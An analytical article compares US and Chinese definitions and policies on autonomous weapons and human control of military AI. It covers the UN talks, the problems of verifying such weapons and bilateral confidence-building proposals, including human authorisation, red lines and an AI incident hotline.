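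On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September, 90 days later, and requires a review every year. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. There was no public sign of a new version by early December.

The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system that a supervisor could monitor and stop would meet that definition, even if no one approved its shots in advance. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 similarly describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

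Beijing cannot rely much on a policy that may change every year. A US Senate committee has approved a defence bill that would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would be harder to change than a directive, but the word "appropriate" would leave just as much room for interpretation.

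### China's five-part test

Chinese officials' public statements sound stricter. In May 2026 Meng Xiangqing, head of the Chinese delegation at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, said that people must keep the final say over weapons. Meng also said that China opposes lethal "intelligent" weapons that lack human control, according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*.

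The formal definition is much narrower. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the UN weapons talks, the government proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with these characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
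- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

The proposed ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics, which is one of 32 possible combinations. The fourth characteristic, killing regardless of target, is enough to exclude from the ban almost any weapon an army would want, since such a weapon would also attack its owner's troops. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The paper describes the list as open-ended, but because a weapon must have every characteristic to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban further.

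*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a law centre at West Point, argues that this threshold leaves out many of the autonomous weapons China is developing. China kept the same threshold in its contributions to the UN talks through 2025. It supports a binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature", which means after countries agree on definitions and scope. Because China's own definition is one of the main points in dispute, it can support a treaty in principle for years without having to sign one.

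*China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum post, describes interviews in which Chinese delegates said they did not consider the definition narrow. They thought rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. That worry is reasonable, but it would justify a ban on weapons with the second and third traits, whether or not they also kill indiscriminately and teach themselves new abilities.

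### One drone under both definitions

Suppose an army sends a small attack drone to search an area of ten by ten kilometres for mobile missile launchers. The drone has no radio link, and its software does not change after launch. The drone attacks the first object its software classifies as a launcher. If it finds none within two hours, it lands and disarms itself.

This is clearly an autonomous weapon under the American definition and would need both rounds of senior approval, but the Chinese test gives a different result.

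| Characteristic in the Chinese test | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethal payload | Yes |
| No human control during the task | Yes, from launch onwards |
| No way to stop it | Yes, until the timer runs out |
| Kills regardless of target | No, it looks for launchers |
| Learns beyond expectations | No, its software is fixed |

Either of the two noes keeps the drone out of the ban. The drone also falls outside China's "acceptable" category, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The Chinese paper proposes only these two categories, so the drone fits neither. If the army adds a radio link that lets an operator cancel the attack, the drone becomes acceptable. If the enemy then jams the link in mid-flight, the drone again fits neither category.

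American policy is looser on this point. A commander who chooses the area, the time limit and the type of target may have exercised appropriate judgement even if nobody can call the drone back. The Chinese ban covers far fewer weapons than the American definition does, but the Chinese standard for permitted weapons is stricter in one respect. It is unclear how strict this standard would be in practice, because the paper lets each country choose its own measures.

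The American boat in the imagined sinking would be legal under either approach, provided that senior officials had approved it. It hit a coast guard cutter by mistake, but it did not attack regardless of target or learn on its own. The Pentagon calls such an accident an "unintended engagement". The Federation of American Scientists quotes the original directive as defining this as damage to people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets". An agreement that made such accidents less common would help the two rival navies more than a ban on weapons that neither wants.

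#### What "meaningful human control" would have to mean

Tianjiao Jiang, the Fudan University scholar, wants the two governments to agree on a definition of meaningful human control. Without one, The Straits Times reports, each could use the same words to justify a different level of autonomy. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, writes in a reply to Sisson that in many systems that officially keep a human in or on the loop, the person gives only formal approval and has little opportunity to intervene.

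A definition that addressed Sun's objection would need specific requirements. For example, the person might have to see the sensor picture as well as the software's label, have at least 30 seconds to decide, and be able to cancel the attack until shortly before impact. The Patriot air-defence system in automatic mode would fail the 30-second requirement, so both governments would want an exception for missile defence. They would then have to agree on whether that exception covers a drone boat shooting at an approaching drone.

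### The UN talks and the case for talking in pairs

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. On 4 September 2026 an expert group agreed on possible elements of an international instrument but left open whether it would be binding, the group's chair told a United Nations committee. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly voted for negotiations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, which had abstained on a similar resolution in 2025, was not among the five. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia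 and Israel opposed this, the Greek news site InfoCom reported, and some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure. On 21 November the conference agreed to give the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

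The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a text that all the others accept. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" this rule. Russia could block a text in Geneva even if the United States and China agreed on it, but it would have no veto in talks between the two of them.

The UN talks concentrate on protecting civilians and on the law of war, but a weapon could fully comply with that law and still start a crisis by hitting a rival's warship in peacetime. Sisson argues that the United States and China have a special responsibility because they lead in developing AI, and Sun expects their dealings to set precedents for other countries.

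An agreement between only the United States and China would not bind Russia, Israel or Turkey, all of which make attack drones that need no operator for at least part of a mission. Campaigners also worry about delay and consider a treaty negotiation with a deadline the only credible approach. But an American promise to Beijing about encounters at sea would not prevent either country from accepting wider rules in Geneva later.

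### What a foreign navy can and cannot check

A passing ship can use radar to track an uncrewed boat's position and speed, a camera to see its markings and where its guns point, and a receiver to detect its weapons radar. A navy could therefore check compliance with rules about any of these using equipment it already has, as American and Soviet crews did under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

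Outside observers cannot reliably tell whether software or a person is in command of a weapon. Radio traffic is a clue, since a remote pilot needs a link, but an autonomous boat may send encrypted status reports that look the same to a listener. A reaction within a few hundredths of a second must come from software, but a programmer could hide this by adding a delay.

Inspections in port would be less useful than they were for missiles, because changing a boat's software is much faster than rebuilding a missile silo. Suppose a tenth of a navy's 1,000 boats carry forbidden software, and inspectors may examine 20 boats chosen at random. They would have about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one of the forbidden boats, but only if the boats ran the same software during the inspection as at sea. The navy could load permitted software into all 100 forbidden boats the night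 before and change it back a day later.

A sealed device could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the boat's program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could compare the fingerprints from before and after a patrol without reading the program itself. They would still need to know what the original program does and to be sure that a second, hidden computer was not steering the boat.

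Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief when it revised its directive in 2023, describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in his reply to Sisson. AI software that could serve a military purpose is also found in civilian networks, so inspectors looking for it might have to enter private companies. Outsiders can also hardly tell which military drones or satellites use AI. Kahl points out that technologies with both civilian and military uses have been particularly difficult to control when those uses were hard to tell apart.

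Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect. They can measure how highly a country has enriched its uranium, and most power stations use fuel enriched far below the level that bombs need. No similar measurement can distinguish a delivery drone's vision software from an attack drone's.

Kahl adds that the openness needed to prove compliance could expose weaknesses or help foreign spies, for instance by revealing the distance at which a boat opens fire.

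### Trust first or inspection first

Xiao Qian, another Chinese participant in the dialogue, considers rebuilding basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward". Xiao describes the rivalry as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Xiao thinks the two sides could begin with less sensitive subjects, such as AI safety principles and best practices, and say openly which areas are too sensitive for cooperation. American arms control has often started instead with inspections, to make up for a lack of trust.

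Xiao is a scholar and does not speak for Beijing, but China's handling of missile notifications is consistent with this preference. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched intercontinental missile after notifying the United States and other countries. In August a US-led group criticised China over missile notifications. China's disarmament ambassador replied that the July notice had been a gesture of goodwill, and that China had no duty under the voluntary code on missile launches that Washington cited because it had not joined the code. Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026) reports the exchange.

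Whether trust is enough depends on what a government gains by cheating. As a hypothetical example, suppose a navy gives a score of 3 to a rule that both sides keep, 1 to having no rule, and 0 to being the only side that keeps the rule. Let *p* be the chance that its rival complies.

If cheating on a compliant rival is worth 2, and the rival complies with probability *p*, the navy expects 3*p* from complying and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from cheating. Complying is better whenever *p* is above 50 percent, so moderate trust is enough.

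If cheating on a rival that complies is worth 4, the expected value of cheating is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. That is always more than the 3*p* expected from complying, so the navy does better by cheating however much it trusts its rival. Only a real risk of exposure changes this. If exposure takes 4 points from the cheat, inspections have to catch more than a quarter of violations before complying becomes the better choice.

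A rule against firing without human approval on peacetime patrols probably resembles the first case, because neither navy would gain much by shooting at the other then. A ban on fast autonomous weapons in wartime looks more like the second, since the side that cheated might win the first battle. Xiao's approach could therefore work for peacetime conduct, but a wartime ban would require the kind of inspections that software makes difficult.

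### Proposals from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Members of this unofficial expert dialogue have suggested measures far more limited than a ban. Kahl and Sun proposed theirs in response to Sisson's model of a military AI crisis. Sisson and Jiang each published further proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals, according to The Straits Times.

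| Proposal | Does it serve both sides? | Can each side check it? | Would it hold in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl: a person authorises any use of weapons in routine encounters | Yes | Hardly, even after a shot | No, it covers only peacetime |
| Kahl: notice of exercises with AI-enabled forces | Yes | Mostly, if they are large | Doubtful |
| Sun: agreed red lines for military AI | Depends on the lines | Depends on the lines | Perhaps, if a breach is easy to recognise |
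| Sisson: only people may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure | Yes | Hardly | More likely than most |
| Jiang: a military hotline for AI incidents | Yes | Yes, by calling | Past calls suggest not |

#### Human authorisation in routine encounters

Kahl's first proposal would have the most effect on the imagined sinking. It would apply to encounters such as fighters intercepting a patrol plane or one ship following another. The boat's software could still mistake the cutter for a missile boat, but an officer would have to approve the missile launch. A hurried officer might accept the wrong identification, although on a routine patrol there should usually be time to check it.

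The drawback is that a boat that lost its link could not shoot, so an opponent could jam the link and then seize the boat. A navy could probably accept that risk for a cheap boat in peacetime.

On an ordinary day, neither navy could confirm that the other was keeping the pledge. A shot would show that something had gone wrong, but not whether an officer had approved it. The navies could make later explanations more believable by recording every approval and sending each other a cryptographic fingerprint of the records each day. After an accident, the navy responsible could release the original record, and the other could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it since. The responsible navy could still have entered false information, but it would have had to plan the deception before the shot.

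The agreement's biggest weakness is that it would cover only peacetime and routine encounters. During a blockade of Taiwan, when a malfunction would be most dangerous, Washington and Beijing might disagree about whether either condition still applied. Requiring each side to announce any suspension of the agreement would help, as with Shugart's fuller agreement on uncrewed craft.

#### Notice of exercises

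Kahl also wants both militaries to notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, then share what they learned about safety. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because satellites and radar can detect a large unannounced exercise. But they cannot show whether the drones used AI, so the rule would work better if it applied to any exercise with more than, say, 50 uncrewed craft.

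The missile dispute suggests that Beijing might give such notice voluntarily but resist being required to. Notice is also less convincing in a crisis, because a government preparing an attack could announce an exercise to explain why its drones were gathering.

#### Red lines

Sun wants the United States, China and other leading powers to agree on military uses of AI that are strictly off limits, in the hope that these limits will work like taboos. Sun does not give a full list but would keep nuclear command and the identification of targets for lethal attacks under a person who approves or supervises each decision. (Xiao also uses "red lines", but for subjects on which the two countries cannot cooperate.)

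Some taboos on weapons have survived major wars. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation was one reason, and it deterred both sides because soldiers would have recognised a gas attack at once. The victim of a missile strike cannot tell whether software chose the target. A red line against attacking certain targets, such as nuclear command centres, would therefore be easier to enforce than one against letting software choose targets.

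#### Cyberattacks and nuclear command

The September papers emphasize cyberattacks, which the Pentagon's directive leaves out. Sisson would let only people start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems, and also wants energy, finance and healthcare protected.

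Kahl's version goes further by extending the 2024 Lima commitment on nuclear launch decisions with a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command, even on a person's orders. Sisson's rule would still allow such an attack if a person started it, so a government that trusted its rival to follow the rule would assume that any intrusion was deliberate. Under Kahl's rule, a government that found a rival's AI in its nuclear network would know that the rival had either broken its pledge or lost control of the program.

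Both countries have a strong interest in a rule like this, even in a crisis, because a government that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons might use them early, which is dangerous for its rival too. But military planners may want the option of disrupting an enemy's nuclear command in a war. Checking compliance would also be difficult, since intruders hide their activity and a victim may be able to tell from its records what a program did but not who started it.

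#### A hotline and smaller steps

Jiang's proposed military hotline for AI incidents would apply to a missile fired from a boat, although none of the cyber rules would. A government could use the hotline to report that an AI operation had been accidental or unauthorised, or that the incident was still under investigation. Test calls would show that the line works, but Beijing's record of unanswered calls is a good reason to doubt that it would answer in a crisis.

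Kahl lists some smaller measures that would need less trust. The two militaries could exchange documents on how they test AI weapons, without sharing the code, and agree on standard messages for accidents. They could also promise not to use AI to imitate each other's officials, and set up ways to check that a voice or text is genuine. These checks would benefit each side even if the other broke its promise.

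### The sceptics' case

Military advantage is probably the simplest reason to expect no serious agreement, since governments rarely give up a weapon while they are building forces around it. The June memorandum commits the Trump administration to "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all rivals. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team setting up the US command circulated its deadlines on 30 November 2026. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning making the enemy spend more than the United States does. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, the defence secretary can delegate powers the department already has. In China, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting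 role on the battlefield to a key one.

This argument is much stronger against a ban than against the dialogue's proposals, most of which would let both countries keep every weapon they own. A navy that required human approval on peacetime patrols would give up little fighting power, because it could switch to faster settings when a war began. But the ability to switch would also make the rule hard to verify and easy to abandon.

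Mistrust affects even modest proposals. The June memorandum accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Xiao describes a Chinese view that American export controls are meant to contain China and preserve American dominance. Another obstacle is that the two governments organize responsibility for AI differently. According to The Straits Times, China's foreign ministry assigns AI to the department that also handles nuclear arms control, while Washington splits it among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. An American negotiator would have to reach agreement with several offices at home before making an offer to Beijing.

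Kahl replies that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals at the height of the Cold War. This is good evidence that enemies can make agreements, but weaker evidence that they can make them about software. Each superpower could count many of the other's missile launchers from space, which can't be done with software. The 1972 naval agreement is a closer precedent for autonomous weapons because it regulated conduct that crews could see.

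The sceptics' last objection is that a country can easily make a promise nobody can check. According to the Lieber Institute article, compliance with existing law depends mainly on each country's reviews of its own new weapons, and China, like other major powers, reveals very little about its reviews. In the United States, the Pentagon issued principles for responsible AI in 2021, but four of the ten project officials surveyed by congressional auditors said their projects' requirements did not match those principles, KJZZ reports. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. If Pentagon projects do not always follow the department's own guidance, Chinese officials have some reason to doubt the promises it makes to them.

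The principles were guidance rather than orders, and most of the ten teams had taken at least first steps towards following them, so the evidence is less damning than it sounds. An international promise could have more effect within each country if the government turned it into an order to its fleet. Engineers would then have a requirement to design for, and a captain would have grounds to refuse a patrol that broke it.

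A government can also give itself more to lose by breaking its promise if it publishes the order, because its rival, its allies and its own legislature could then quote the text after a violation. It could also invite foreign officers to watch a boat hold fire until someone approves the shot. This would show that the boat can wait for approval, though not that it will do so at sea, and both navies would at least have seen how such a rule works.
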